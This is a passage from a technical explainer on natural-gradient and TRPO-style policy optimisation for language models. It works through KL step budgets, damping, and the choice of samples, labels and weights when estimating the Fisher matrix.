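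Developers who fine-tune language models mostly avoid this danger by taking small steps. Melo and colleagues cite typical learning rates of 0.000003 or less, with thousands of generated responses per update, and point out that training this cautiously requires many more responses.

In the three-response example, most of the benefit of the natural gradient comes from the length of the step. If we rescale the plain gradient so that it also spends 0.01 nats, its predicted gain in reward is 95% of the natural gradient's for the first policy and 90% for the second. The direction matters much more when parameters differ greatly in their effect on the output. The Fisher matrix in Sohl-Dickstein's two-parameter example is nearly singular, so rounding its entries would distort the results. Exactly, it is

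$$F = \begin{pmatrix} 82/9 & 1\\ 1 & 1/9\end{pmatrix}$$

If the reward rises at the same rate with both parameters, so that $g = (1, 1)$, the natural gradient step increases the reward by a predicted 3.42 with a KL budget of 0.01 nats. The plain gradient step, rescaled to the same budget, increases it by a predicted 0.084.

Capping the step's length in parameter space does not solve the problem either, because steps of the same length can produce very different KL divergences. In *ISOPO*, Abrahamsen (2025) compared two ways of scaling each response's gradient when training Qwen-3 0.6B on grade-school mathematics problems. One version divides the gradient $v$ of each response's log-probability by an estimate of $\sqrt{v^\top Fv}$, so that every response contributes about the same KL before its advantage scales it. The other divides by the ordinary length of $v$. After 50 steps, both had higher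 validation scores than the baselines, but only the Fisher version had drifted less from the initial policy. The note has one author and reports a few runs of one small model, so the result is suggestive at best. The method also limits each response's contribution but not the total, which can exceed any budget if many responses push in the same direction.

### Rare good responses

When each response has its own logit, we can write the natural gradient down without inverting anything. The Fisher matrix is $\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$. Multiplying it by the vector of advantages $A$ gives, for response $i$,

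$$(FA)_i = p_iA_i - p_i\sum_j p_jA_j = p_iA_i = g_i$$

because the advantages average to zero under the policy. So $A$ solves $F\Delta = g$, and the natural gradient adds a multiple of each response's advantage to its logit. The plain gradient adds a multiple of $p_iA_i$, which holds a rare response back in proportion to its rarity. With a multiplier of 1, the natural gradient raises the probability of the good response from 1% to 2.7% in a single step, and the plain gradient raises it to 1.02%.

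Strictly, $F$ has no inverse here, because raising all three logits equally changes no probability. Every solution of $F\Delta = g$ gives the same policy, and the Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse gives the shortest one. *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) uses this form of the natural gradient to analyse language model training. Martens notes that the pseudoinverse is sound if $g$ and $F$ come from the same data. A direction that changes no probability on those data can't change the expected reward there either. This no longer holds if $g$ includes prompts that $F$ leaves out, and the constrained problem may then allow unlimited reward at zero predicted KL.

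In this example, $g^\top F^{-1}g$ is the variance of the reward, so the update that uses the full KL budget is $\sqrt{2\delta}\,A/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the reward. GRPO also divides advantages by the standard deviation, but it then takes an ordinary gradient step, in which rare responses still have less influence. It also computes a separate standard deviation for each prompt, whereas a KL budget averaged over a batch of prompts gives one multiplier for all of them.

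Kakade shows how much the weighting can matter in an example with two states, each with its own parameter. The ordinary gradient weights each state by how often the policy visits it. It first improves the action in the common state, which makes the other state even rarer. The probability of that state falls from 0.2 to one in ten million, and the average reward stays at 1 for a very long time, although 2 is possible. The natural gradient reaches the optimal policy in about a ten-millionth of the time, even though the ordinary gradient gains reward faster at the start. Kakade computed these gradients exactly, but when they are estimated from samples, a policy has to produce a rare response before training can reinforce it. A response with a probability of 1% appears in only about 8% of groups of eight samples.

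### Responses that share parameters

The responses of a language model do not have logits of their own. They share parameters, and the natural gradient then fits the advantages as closely as those parameters allow. Kakade derives this from a least-squares problem: choose weights $w$ so that $w^\top s$ predicts the advantage of a response from its score $s$. Setting the derivative of the mean squared error to zero gives

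$$\mathbb{E}[ss^\top]\,w = \mathbb{E}[sA], \quad\text{that is,}\quad Fw = g$$

so the best weights are the natural gradient. To first order, a step along it changes the log-probability of each response in proportion to its fitted advantage.

A response's fitted advantage may have the wrong sign. Suppose the three responses again have probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, but a single parameter raises the second and third logits together. The advantages are −0.2, 0.8 and −0.2. The fit assigns the second and third responses their weighted average, 0.47, so the update makes the third response more likely even though its reward is zero. The natural gradient corrects for how strongly each parameter affects the probabilities, but it cannot adjust two logits separately when the parameters only change them together.

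### TRPO step by step

TRPO turns the formula into an algorithm for networks whose Fisher matrix is too large to store. For a language model, one update would run as follows.

1. The current policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, and the training code estimates an advantage for every token.
2. The code computes the gradient $g$ of a surrogate objective $L$, the batch average of each token's importance ratio times its advantage. At the current parameters, this is the policy gradient.
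3. The code solves $Fx = g$ approximately by conjugate gradients, an algorithm that only needs to multiply $F$ by vectors.
4. It scales $x$ by $\sqrt{2\delta/x^\top Fx}$, so that the predicted KL equals the budget.
5. A line search measures the actual KL and the surrogate objective at the new parameters. If the KL exceeds $\delta$ or the objective has not improved, the code shortens the step by a constant factor and tries again.

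The multiplication in the third step uses the formula $F = D^\top(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top)D$ from the previous section, where $D$ is the Jacobian of the logits. A forward pass with derivatives computes $u = Dv$, the change in the logits that a step $v$ would cause. The code then subtracts the mean of $u$ under the policy from each entry of $u$ and multiplies each result by that token's probability. A standard backward pass multiplies the resulting vector by $D^\top$. Computing one product this way takes about as much compute as one gradient and doesn't require forming $F$.

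Conjugate gradients starts from zero and extends the solution by one new direction per iteration. Its first iterate is a multiple of $g$, so stopping there gives an ordinary gradient step. In the example with $g = (1, 1)$, the second iteration reaches the exact solution and raises the predicted gain from 0.084 to 3.42. Schulman and colleagues used 10 iterations for policies with thousands of parameters and found that more iterations did not speed up learning. Ten products with $F$ per update would take over 90% of the computing time, so they computed $F$ on a tenth of the data, which made the products take about as long as the gradient.

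The line search is necessary because the step-size formula can be accurate for one policy and wrong for another. With a budget of 0.01 nats, the formula's step moves the policy with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 by 0.0107 nats, as in the earlier numerical check. The policy with probabilities 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 moves by 0.0167 nats, because the Fisher matrix grows faster along the step. Halving that step reduces the KL to 0.0032 nats. Schulman and colleagues report that without the line search, the algorithm occasionally took steps that ruined the policy.

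The search reuses responses the old policy generated, so it can detect a step that is too long but not a wrong advantage estimate.

### The improvement bound

The theory behind TRPO guarantees improvement for a different and much more cautious algorithm. Write $L(\pi')$ for the expected reward that the surrogate objective predicts for a new policy $\pi'$. It counts the changed choices at each step but assumes that the policy still encounters the same situations as before. Schulman and colleagues prove that the true expected reward satisfies

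$$J(\pi') \;\ge\; L(\pi') - C\,\max_s \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi'(\cdot\mid s)\big), \qquad C = \frac{4\epsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $s$ is a situation (for a language model, the text so far), $\epsilon$ is the largest absolute advantage, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. The proof runs both policies with the same random numbers, so that they make the same choice as often as possible. The surrogate correctly accounts for their first disagreement, so an error requires at least two. If they disagree with probability at most $\alpha$ at each step, the error is therefore of order $\alpha^2$. The smallest possible $\alpha$ is the total variation between the policies, and its square never exceeds the KL divergence.

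At the old policy, the right-hand side equals the current expected reward, so maximising the right-hand side can never make the policy worse.

The steps that the bound can certify are tiny, however. In any situation, the surrogate gain is at most $2\epsilon$ times the total variation, hence at most $2\epsilon\sqrt{K}$, where $K$ is the largest KL divergence. Summed over discounted time, that is $2\epsilon\sqrt K/(1-\gamma)$. For the gain to exceed the penalty $CK$, we need

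$$K < \left(\frac{1-\gamma}{2\gamma}\right)^2$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the value in the TRPO experiments, this is 0.000026 nats. The experiments used a budget of 0.01 nats, about 400 times as much.

The practical algorithm gives up the guarantee in three places. It replaces the penalty with a hard limit that theory does not determine. It limits the average KL over situations instead of the largest, since a separate constraint for every situation would be impractical. And it treats the estimated advantages as if they were exact. Schulman and colleagues could test the limit on the largest KL only on balancing a pole on a cart, where it learned somewhat more slowly than the limit on the average. For the average KL, *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) later proved a weaker guarantee, which caps how much worse an update can make the policy by an amount that depends on $\delta$. So improvement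 at almost every update is something that the experiments show and the theory does not promise. (Later work adapts the bound to language models, whose responses have a finite length.)

### Damping

A step within the KL budget can still be very long in parameter space. For Sohl-Dickstein's matrix and $g = (1, 1)$, the natural gradient step for a KL budget of 0.01 nats changes the second parameter by 3.8. The predicted KL is exact in that example, but the predicted gain assumes that the reward gradient stays constant over the whole step.

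Damping replaces $F$ with $F + cI$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. This is equivalent to adding $\tfrac c2\|\Delta\|^2$ to the KL divergence that the multiplier scales. Sohl-Dickstein's matrix multiplies steps in one direction by 9.2 and steps at right angles to it by 0.0013, and the natural gradient divides the gradient's components in those directions by the same numbers. With $c = 0.1$, it divides them by 9.3 and 0.1013 instead. This shortens the first component by about 1% and the second, which is the longer one, by a factor of 76. After rescaling to 0.01 nats, the step has a length of 2.6 instead of 3.9, and the predicted gain falls from 3.4 to 2.3. As $c$ grows, the step's direction approaches that of the ordinary gradient.

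Damping also makes the step-size formula easy to misuse. A program may replace $x^\top Fx$ with $g^\top x$, which takes less computation and has the same value if $x$ solves $Fx = g$. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the formula with $F$, and van Heeswijk gives the form that reduces to $g^\top x$. But if $x$ solves the damped equation, $g^\top x$ includes the damping term. In the example, the step would then use only 3% of its KL budget.

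Damping also limits the effect of sampling noise in the gradient. With $N$ independent samples and $d$ parameters, this noise adds about $d/N$ times the variance of the advantage to $g^\top F^{-1}g$, provided that the size of the advantage is unrelated to the score. The true value of $g^\top F^{-1}g$ cannot exceed that variance, because it measures how much of the advantage the parameters can explain. For TRPO's largest robot policy, with 8,206 parameters and a million simulated steps per update, the noise term is about 0.8% of the variance. For a language model with billions of parameters and thousands of responses, the noise term would be far larger than the true value, and an undamped natural gradient would use nearly all of its KL budget on noise. Damping suppresses the noise in every direction where the curvature is well below $c$.

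The right amount of damping has to be found by experiment. Kakade added about 0.001 times the identity to the Fisher matrix because the policies became nearly deterministic during training, which drives the scores and the matrix towards zero. Controlling this term more carefully made the Tetris policy improve faster and reach a higher score. Martens argues that no single value suits a whole training run and recommends adjusting it during training, as earlier second-order optimisers did. In his experience with one of those optimisers, damped updates made much more progress than undamped ones, even when he gave the undamped updates the best possible length.

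### How far the step depends on the parameterisation

The predicted KL of a small step is the same in any parameterisation, but the new policy that a natural gradient step produces can depend on the parameterisation. Martens shows that the new policy is exactly the same if the steps are infinitesimal or if the change of parameters is affine (a linear map plus a constant shift). Otherwise, a straight line in one set of parameters is a curve in the other, so the two updates end at different policies.

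Suppose a policy gives a good response a probability of 0.2, and the parameter is either the logit or the probability itself. With a budget of 0.01 nats, the natural gradient raises the probability to 0.263 if the parameter is the logit and to 0.257 if it is the probability. The measured KLs are 0.0107 and 0.0089 nats, respectively. With a budget of 0.0001 nats, both parameters give 0.2057. The plain gradient update depends much more on the choice of parameter. With a learning rate of 1, it gives 0.227 for the logit and an impossible 1.2 for the probability.

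Damping breaks the invariance even for infinitesimal steps, because the length $\|\Delta\|$ depends on the choice of parameters. Kakade damped $F$ by adding the identity matrix, which probably explains why the natural gradient's learning curves changed slightly when Kakade multiplied one parameter of a control problem by ten. Kakade attributed the change to the way $F$ weights states by how often the policy visits them, but Martens's proof of invariance allows any such weighting and covers affine changes such as this rescaling.

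Invariance is also a weak argument for the Fisher matrix in particular, because Martens shows that the Gauss–Newton matrix and the empirical Fisher have the same property. A developer therefore cannot use invariance to decide which samples or labels to use when computing the matrix.

### A hard limit or a penalty

For a single update, a KL limit and a KL penalty are interchangeable. The limit $\delta$ gives the same step as a penalty with the weight

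$$\lambda = \sqrt{\frac{g^\top F^{-1}g}{2\delta}}$$

Fixing the penalty $\lambda$ and fixing the KL budget $\delta$ give different step sizes over many updates, because $g$ and $F$ change. With a fixed $\lambda$, the predicted KL is $g^\top F^{-1}g/(2\lambda^2)$. In the three-response example, this is proportional to the variance of the reward, which is 0.16 for the first policy and 0.0099 for the second, so the same penalty allows about 16 times as much KL for the first policy. If the developer multiplies all rewards by ten, the predicted KL of every update rises a hundredfold with a fixed $\lambda$ but doesn't change with a fixed $\delta$.

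Schulman and colleagues explain in the PPO paper that TRPO uses a hard KL limit because no single penalty weight worked well across problems, or even throughout one problem. The TRPO robot experiments support this explanation. The natural gradient did well on the two easier tasks but failed at hopping and walking, even with the best fixed penalty the team found by trying step sizes a factor of three apart. These results are averages over five runs with small networks. The TRPO paper also gives no figures for a KL limit without a line search, so part of the advantage may be due to the search.

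Under a hard KL limit, every update uses the whole budget, so the policy moves just as far when there is almost nothing to gain. If the rewards in a batch differ by only 0.001 because the reward model is slightly noisy, the formula still uses 0.01 nats to make the higher-scoring responses more likely. With a fixed penalty, that update's KL would be a million times smaller than if the rewards differed by 1. A developer can combine the two by taking the penalty's step and shortening it to the limit if its predicted KL exceeds $\delta$.

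### Comparing predicted and measured KL

After an update, the training code can run the old and new policies on the same batch of text, compute the KL divergence between their full next-token distributions at each position, and average it. The result should be close to $\tfrac12\Delta^\top F\Delta$, with $F$ averaged over the same positions. Here $\Delta$ has to be the measured change in the parameters, not the learning rate times the gradient, because optimisers such as Adam rescale the gradient and add momentum.

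If the measured and predicted KL disagree, the developer can repeat the measurement with the same step scaled to half and a quarter of its length. For the policy with probabilities 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the measured KL exceeds the prediction by 67% at full length, 28% at half and 13% at a quarter. An error that shrinks like this comes from the higher-order terms, and a shorter step fixes it, while other patterns have other causes.

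| Result of the comparison | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The relative error shrinks with the step | The step is too long for the quadratic approximation |
| The ratio of measured to predicted KL is the same at every length | The Fisher matrix is wrong: unsuitable samples, a per-token average compared with a per-response one, or a damping term left in |
| The measured KL does not approach zero as the step does | The code that supplies the old probabilities computes them differently from the training code |
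| The numbers agree on the batch but not on new prompts | The Fisher matrix comes from too few prompts |

A smaller learning rate fixes only the first of these problems. A constant factor can correct a Fisher matrix with the wrong scale if the ratio of that scale to the correct one stays the same across updates. If the ratio varies between updates, the matrix misjudges some directions more than others, and the natural gradient computed from it also points the wrong way.

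## Estimating the Fisher matrix: which samples and which labels

Both the predicted KL and the step-size formula require a Fisher matrix, which the training code has to estimate from samples. The estimate is a weighted average of outer products of scores,

$$\hat F = \frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N w_n\, s(y_n\mid x_n)\,s(y_n\mid x_n)^\top$$

so the developer has to choose the contexts $x_n$ (prompts and any preceding text), the source of the outputs $y_n$, and the weights $w_n$. The Fisher matrix itself needs outputs from the current policy and equal weights. Many programs use other outputs or weights, and papers often call the result "the Fisher" all the same.

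### Contexts, outputs and weights

The Fisher matrix measures how much an update changes the model's output distribution on the contexts used to estimate it. These contexts need no labels, because the model supplies the outputs, and *Inconsistency-Aware Minimization* (2026) notes that unlabelled data is enough. A developer who wants to keep an update within a KL budget on the training prompts should estimate the matrix on those prompts. Finding out how much fine-tuning disturbs the model's general abilities requires more general prompts.

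For a single next token, the code doesn't need to sample an output, because the formula $D^\top(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top)D$ averages exactly over the whole vocabulary. Exact averaging is impossible for whole responses, so the code samples responses from the policy and either takes the outer product of each response's score or applies the exact formula at every position.

*MixSD* (2026), a paper on teaching language models new facts, estimates the diagonal of the Fisher matrix using 979 examples from five benchmarks of mathematics, programming and general knowledge. For each example, the code sums the log-probabilities of the tokens in the benchmark's answer, computes the gradient of that sum and squares each entry. It then averages the squares over all examples with equal weights. The contexts suit the estimate's purpose, which is to measure how far fine-tuning moves the model along directions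 that matter for general tasks. But the answers come from the benchmarks rather than the model, so the result is an empirical Fisher.

Summing over tokens before squaring makes this substitution more serious, because the products of scores at different positions need not average to zero in text that the model did not write. Suppose an answer has 100 tokens whose scores are independent, each with a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.16. The square of the summed score then averages 116, while the sum of the squared scores averages 17.

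### The case against the empirical Fisher

Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, give the most detailed criticism of using recorded labels. They point out that the name is misleading. An empirical estimate normally replaces an expectation with samples from the same distribution, but here the expectation is over the model's outputs and the samples come from the data. (Statisticians often use "empirical Fisher" for a different matrix, which samples the inputs but still averages over the model's outputs. That one is harmless.)

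In the example with token probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, where the only parameter is the second token's logit, the Fisher value is 0.16. If the second token makes up a fraction $q$ of the recorded labels, the empirical Fisher is $0.04 + 0.6q$. The two agree only at $q = 0.2$, when the data match the model. At $q = 0.9$, the empirical Fisher is 0.58, more than three times the Fisher value of 0.16.

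Kunstner and colleagues show that the two matrices converge as training approaches a minimum only if some setting of the parameters reproduces the true distribution of labels and there is enough data to find it. Defenders of the empirical Fisher often cite this convergence, but small models tend to fail the first condition. In one logistic regression experiment with 1,000 points, the empirical Fisher was accurate at the minimum when the model matched the process that generated the data, and badly wrong when it did not. The mismatched models classified at least 85% of the points correctly, compared with 73% for the matched one, so high accuracy does not show that the empirical Fisher is safe to use.

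Large networks can meet the first condition but usually fail the second, because they have enough parameters to fit the training labels almost perfectly. Every recorded label then has a score near zero, so the empirical Fisher is also near zero. For example, a model might choose between two tokens, with one parameter that sets the logit of the recorded token. If that token has probability $p$, the gradient of its log-probability is $1-p$, the Fisher value is $p(1-p)$ and the empirical Fisher is $(1-p)^2$.

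| Probability of the recorded token | Gradient | Fisher value | Empirical Fisher | Gradient ÷ Fisher | Gradient ÷ empirical Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 5 | 1.25 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 | 1.01 | 100 |

With the empirical Fisher, the step is small while the model's predictions are poor and very large once it has almost nothing left to learn. Kunstner and colleagues argue that this inverse scaling makes the step size particularly hard to choose, because the right size depends on where training starts.

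Another argument for the empirical Fisher is that it is formally a Gauss–Newton matrix if one counts the softmax as part of the network. Kunstner and colleagues accept the algebra but deny that it justifies using the empirical Fisher. A Gauss–Newton matrix approximates the Hessian well when the residuals are small. Here the residual is the derivative of $-\ln p$ with respect to $p$, which is $-1/p$, so its magnitude is at least 1 however good the fit.

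Their optimisation experiments used small linear models and the full dataset at every step, with the step size and damping tuned separately for each method. On one classification dataset, the empirical Fisher worked about as well as the true one. On another, it gave the right direction but steps of the wrong length, and on a regression dataset of house prices its updates at times pointed almost opposite to the natural gradient. These results show that the empirical Fisher can be a poor substitute for the true one, but not how often this would happen with a language model. *Towards Guided Descent* (2025) suggests that the gap is widest early in training or when a model is poorly calibrated. This is only a rough guide, because a two-class model that starts by giving both classes a probability of 50% has identical empirical and true Fisher matrices, whatever the labels are.

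### Why the empirical Fisher is still in use

The main attraction of the empirical Fisher is convenience, since supervised training already computes gradients at the recorded labels, whereas model-drawn labels need another backward pass. *Where to Adapt Matters* (2026), a study of which layers to fine-tune, uses the diagonal of the empirical Fisher, citing the computation needed to average over the model's outputs. *Complete-SVD* (2026), a paper on compressing language models, adds that the correct label is the most important one for the loss. That is a fair reason to use the recorded labels if the aim is to preserve the loss on them, but it doesn't imply that the matrix will predict KL divergence, which depends on every output the model might produce.

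Kunstner and colleagues point out that drawing one label per input from the model gives an unbiased estimate of the Fisher matrix with the same amount of computation as the empirical Fisher. Saving computation is therefore little reason to prefer the empirical Fisher when the labels are next tokens, since the logits are already available and sampling from them takes almost no time. Computation becomes an obstacle when the estimate needs whole responses, which the model has to generate token by token.

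A better defence of the empirical Fisher is that it contains information about gradient noise. It is the average of $g_ng_n^\top$, where $g_n$ is the gradient from one randomly chosen example, and it equals the covariance of the gradients plus the outer product of their mean. An optimiser can use this to take smaller steps where the gradient is noisy. Kunstner and colleagues suggest that this may explain the practical success of methods based on the empirical Fisher, though they did not test the explanation on large networks.

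### The improved empirical Fisher

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *An Improved Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, keep the recorded labels and correct the scaling. Let $J$ be the matrix whose rows are the loss gradients of the $N$ examples in a batch. When there are far more parameters than examples, the update with the empirical Fisher and negligible damping is

$$\Delta = -\eta\, J^\top (JJ^\top)^{-1}\mathbf 1$$

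where $\mathbf 1$ is a vector of ones and $\eta$ a step size. Multiplying by $J$ gives the first-order change in each example's loss, which is $-\eta$ for all of them. So the update tries to reduce every loss by the same amount. An example that the model has nearly mastered has a tiny gradient, and the update must move a long way along it to achieve the same reduction.

The improved version replaces each 1 with $\|\nabla_z \ell_n\|^2$, the squared length of the gradient of example $n$'s loss with respect to the logits. This value shrinks as the model learns the example, and the code obtains it during the normal backward pass. The corresponding matrix is the empirical Fisher with each example's outer product divided by its squared length $\|\nabla_z \ell_n\|^2$.

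In the two-token example, the improved matrix is 0.5 at both probabilities, and the steps are 1.6 and 0.02 instead of 1.25 and 100, so the step no longer explodes. But the Fisher value at a probability of 0.99 is 0.0099, so using the improved matrix would overstate the KL divergence of a step by a factor of about fifty. The two values differ because Wu and colleagues derive their correction from a version of Gauss–Newton that leaves out the curvature of the softmax. The method may give a good update direction, but a developer can't use its matrix in the KL budget formula without measuring the scale separately.

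Their evaluation also concerns direction. For an update $\Delta$, they compute

$$\gamma(\Delta) = \frac{\sqrt{\Delta^\top F\Delta}}{|\Delta^\top\nabla\mathcal L|}$$

with exact products of $F$ and a vector, where $\mathcal L$ is the training loss. A low value means a large predicted change in loss for a given KL, and the natural gradient has the lowest value possible. Doubling $\Delta$ leaves $\gamma$ unchanged. Across fifteen fine-tuning tasks, with near-zero damping, the empirical Fisher usually did worse than the plain gradient. The improved version did better than the plain gradient throughout, and for most of training it also beat a Fisher matrix estimated from one model-drawn label per example.

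Fourteen of these tasks involved fine-tuning the language model T5-base on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. This meant training either small additions to the weight matrices (LoRA) or only a set of vectors placed before the input (prompt tuning). The average test scores were as follows.

| Optimiser | Prompt tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned standard optimiser (Adafactor or AdamW) | 77.1 | 80.1 |
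| Plain gradient | 67.4 | 77.3 |
| Empirical Fisher | 48.1 | 63.1 |
| Fisher from one model-drawn label | 69.7 | 76.5 |
| Improved empirical Fisher | 79.3 | 79.3 |

The unbiased estimate probably did so poorly because one draw from a confident model usually returns the recorded label. At a probability of 0.99 in the two-token example, the squared score is 0.0001 in 99 draws out of 100 and 0.98 in the remaining one. The average is 0.0099, but estimating it to within 10% takes about 10,000 draws. A single draw therefore usually has the same defect as the empirical Fisher. With the best damping for each stage, the model-drawn estimate gave directions about as good as the improved method's. However, the best value varied a great deal between tasks and stages, while the improved method worked with hardly any damping.

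In these tests, the improved method does fairly clearly better than the plain empirical Fisher, at least for classification with few trainable parameters. The tests do not include long generated responses or training on a reward.

### Squaring the gradient of a whole batch

Computing a separate gradient for every example is slow in standard software, which is built to return only the batch average. If the labels are drawn from the model, this average is enough to estimate the diagonal of $F$. The gradients of the $B$ examples in a batch are then independent with mean zero, so the products of gradients from different examples are zero in expectation, and $B$ times the elementwise square of the average gradient is an unbiased estimate of the diagonal.

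Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) used this method in *Sophia*, an optimiser for pretraining language models. One of its two curvature estimators draws a label for each input from the model's softmax, computes the batch gradient with those labels, squares it and multiplies by the batch size. The optimiser does this only every ten steps, which adds about 5% to training compute. They reported that *Sophia* reached the same loss as Adam in half the steps on models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. This speed-up can't be attributed to the estimator alone, because the optimiser also clips each entry of its update.

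With recorded labels, the products of different examples' gradients no longer average to zero. Lin, Dangel and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Remove the Square-Root in Adaptive Gradient Methods?*, interpret the squared batch gradient as an empirical Fisher for all the labels jointly, and note that the estimate from a small batch is biased. The bias can be large. Suppose the model gives the second token a probability of 0.2, but half the recorded labels are that token. The scores have a mean of 0.3 and a variance of 0.25. Squaring each score separately gives an average of 0.34. Squaring the mean of 100 scores and multiplying by 100 gives, on average, 0.25 + 100 × 0.09 = 9.25. The true Fisher value is 0.16.

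### What Adam stores during policy optimisation

In policy optimisation, the policy generates the responses, so the samples needed to estimate $F$ are already available. Averaging the outer products of the scores of responses drawn from the current policy gives an unbiased estimate of $F$ for those prompts. The scores must not include the advantages, because KL divergence doesn't depend on reward. Abrahamsen's method, ISOPO, leaves them out by running the backward pass on the log-probabilities alone.

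To estimate each response's KL with little compute, Abrahamsen replaces the squared sum of gradients over positions with the sum of their squares. This assumes that gradients at different positions are uncorrelated. The computation at one position affects every later token, so the gradients in the code are not exactly the scores of successive tokens, and the assumption is a heuristic. Abrahamsen also divides the estimate by the average squared size of the gradients, so it does not give KL in nats.

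Adam, the optimiser that most language model training uses, already keeps a running average of squared gradients, and the paper that introduced it described this average as an approximation to the diagonal of the Fisher matrix. For a policy gradient, the stored quantity is

$$v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)\Big(\frac1B\sum_{n=1}^B A_n s_n\Big)^2$$

where $\beta_2$ is typically close to 1. Adam then divides a running average of the gradient by $\sqrt v$.

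The distortion is visible in the policy with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, where only the second response earns a reward. The Fisher values of the second and third logits are 0.16 and 0.09, so the policy is 1.8 times as sensitive to the second. Weighting the squared scores by squared advantages gives 0.0832 and 0.0048, a ratio of 17. If the code averages over 64 responses before squaring, the ratio becomes 57, and taking the square root reduces it to 7.5. None of these ratios has any particular connection to the Fisher ratio of 1.8. Multiplying all rewards by ten would also multiply $v$ by a hundred without changing $F$.

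When every response in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero, so the group adds nothing to Adam's $v$ even though it still contributes to the Fisher matrix. For example, a policy that always solves a certain mathematics problem may still write many different solutions, and an update driven by other problems can considerably change the probabilities of those solutions. $v$ does not measure this sensitivity. As the policy improves and more groups become uniformly correct, $v$ reflects a shrinking share of the prompts.

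The running average also includes gradients computed at earlier parameter values. In *Fishers for Free?*, Li, Dangel and colleagues (2025) say the average covers about 10,000 steps for $\beta_2 = 0.999$, but the formula gives about 1,000. Even 1,000 steps may be longer than an entire reinforcement learning run.

Li and colleagues tested whether Adam's average can nevertheless replace the Fisher diagonal in uses such as merging models, choosing weights to delete and protecting old skills during new training. It did about as well in all six settings and avoided a computation that took up to 14 hours. However, they compared it with the empirical Fisher, and in most settings only the relative size of the entries mattered. In the one application where the absolute scale mattered, learning image classes in sequence, accuracy was 76% with the empirical Fisher, 75% with Adam's average after rescaling,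 and 62% without rescaling. So the stored average can be good enough for ranking parameters in supervised training. The experiments don't support reading it as a KL divergence in nats, and none of them involved advantages.

Adam's square root also departs from the natural gradient. If two parameters have Fisher values of 9.11 and 0.11, a diagonal natural gradient divides their gradients by numbers that differ by a factor of about 83, while the root reduces that factor to about 9. The root also makes the step independent of the scale of the loss. Lin and colleagues removed the root from RMSProp, a close relative of Adam, and corrected the scale by multiplying the squared gradient by the batch size. With modern learning-rate schedules, this version matched the original on vision transformers and generalised better on convolutional networks. The root helped when the learning rate was constant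 and the original settings were used. Removing it brings the algorithm closer in form to a second-order method, but the matrix still comes from recorded labels and would still contain the advantages in a policy gradient.

### Truncated and greedy decoding

Responses from the current policy can still be the wrong samples if the generating software changes the probabilities before sampling. A common setting discards improbable tokens and rescales the probabilities of the rest. If it removes the rarest of the three responses, the samples follow (0.778, 0.222, 0) instead of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). With the logits as parameters, the mean score under these samples is the difference between the two distributions, (0.078, 0.022, −0.1). The derivation of the Fisher matrix from KL divergence requires the mean score to be zero, so it no longer applies.

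The diagonal entries change from 0.21, 0.16 and 0.09 to 0.179, 0.173 and 0.01, so the estimate for the third logit is one ninth of the correct value. An update that raises this logit would appear to cause almost no KL divergence, although it can bring back the kind of response that truncation removed from the samples.

A developer who always generates with truncation may want the KL of the truncated policy instead. The code then has to compute the scores from the rescaled probabilities too, which restores their zero mean. The resulting matrix is correct as long as the update doesn't change which tokens truncation keeps. If it does, the KL can jump or become infinite.

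Lowering the sampling temperature sharpens the distribution and has a similar but milder effect. At a temperature of 0.5, the three probabilities become 0.907, 0.074 and 0.019. If the code still computes scores at a temperature of 1, its estimate for the second logit is 0.084, about half the true value.

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so in the example every sample is the first response. The estimate is then the outer product of (0.3, −0.2, −0.1) with itself, a matrix of rank one. For any change at right angles to that vector, this matrix gives a KL of zero. One such change raises the second logit by 0.2 and lowers the third by 0.4. The true matrix gives 0.012 nats for it, which is more than a typical budget for one update. Kunstner and colleagues mention that some programs deliberately use the most probable label because it removes sampling noise. In regression with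 normally distributed errors, the most probable output is the prediction itself, so the score is always zero and so is the whole matrix.

### Responses from an older policy

Reinforcement learning code often takes several updates on one batch of responses, or generates responses while training continues, so the rollout policy is older than the current one. Suppose the rollout policy had probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and an update with a KL divergence of about 0.01 nats has since changed them to 0.645, 0.263 and 0.092. The second logit's Fisher value is now 0.194. Estimating it from the old samples gives 0.164 with newly computed scores, which is 15% too low, and 0.16 with the old scores.

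Weighting each sample by its importance ratio removes this bias, because

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\text{rollout}}}\Big[\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{rollout}}(y)}\,ss^\top\Big] = \mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[ss^\top] = F$$

The equation requires that the rollout policy can produce every response the current policy can. Weights can therefore correct for a different temperature but not for truncation. In the truncated example, they bring the second logit's estimate to 0.156, close to the true 0.16, while the third logit's stays at 0.009 instead of 0.09. (The probabilities in the denominator also have to be those of the generating software, which may differ slightly from what the training code computes.)

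The weights vary little for a single token, but the ratio for a whole response is a product over all its tokens, so its variance grows quickly with length. $N$ weighted samples are worth roughly $N$ divided by the mean squared ratio in unweighted samples. If the log-ratio is approximately normal, the mean squared ratio is $e^{2K}$, where $K$ is the KL divergence from the rollout policy to the current one.

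| KL per response (nats) | Mean squared ratio | What 1,000 responses are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.02 | 980 |
| 0.1 | 1.22 | 819 |
| 1 | 7.4 | 135 |
| 3 | 403 | 2.5 |

For long responses, even a small change in the policy per token can therefore waste most of a batch. Capping the largest importance ratios reduces the variance but brings back some of the bias.

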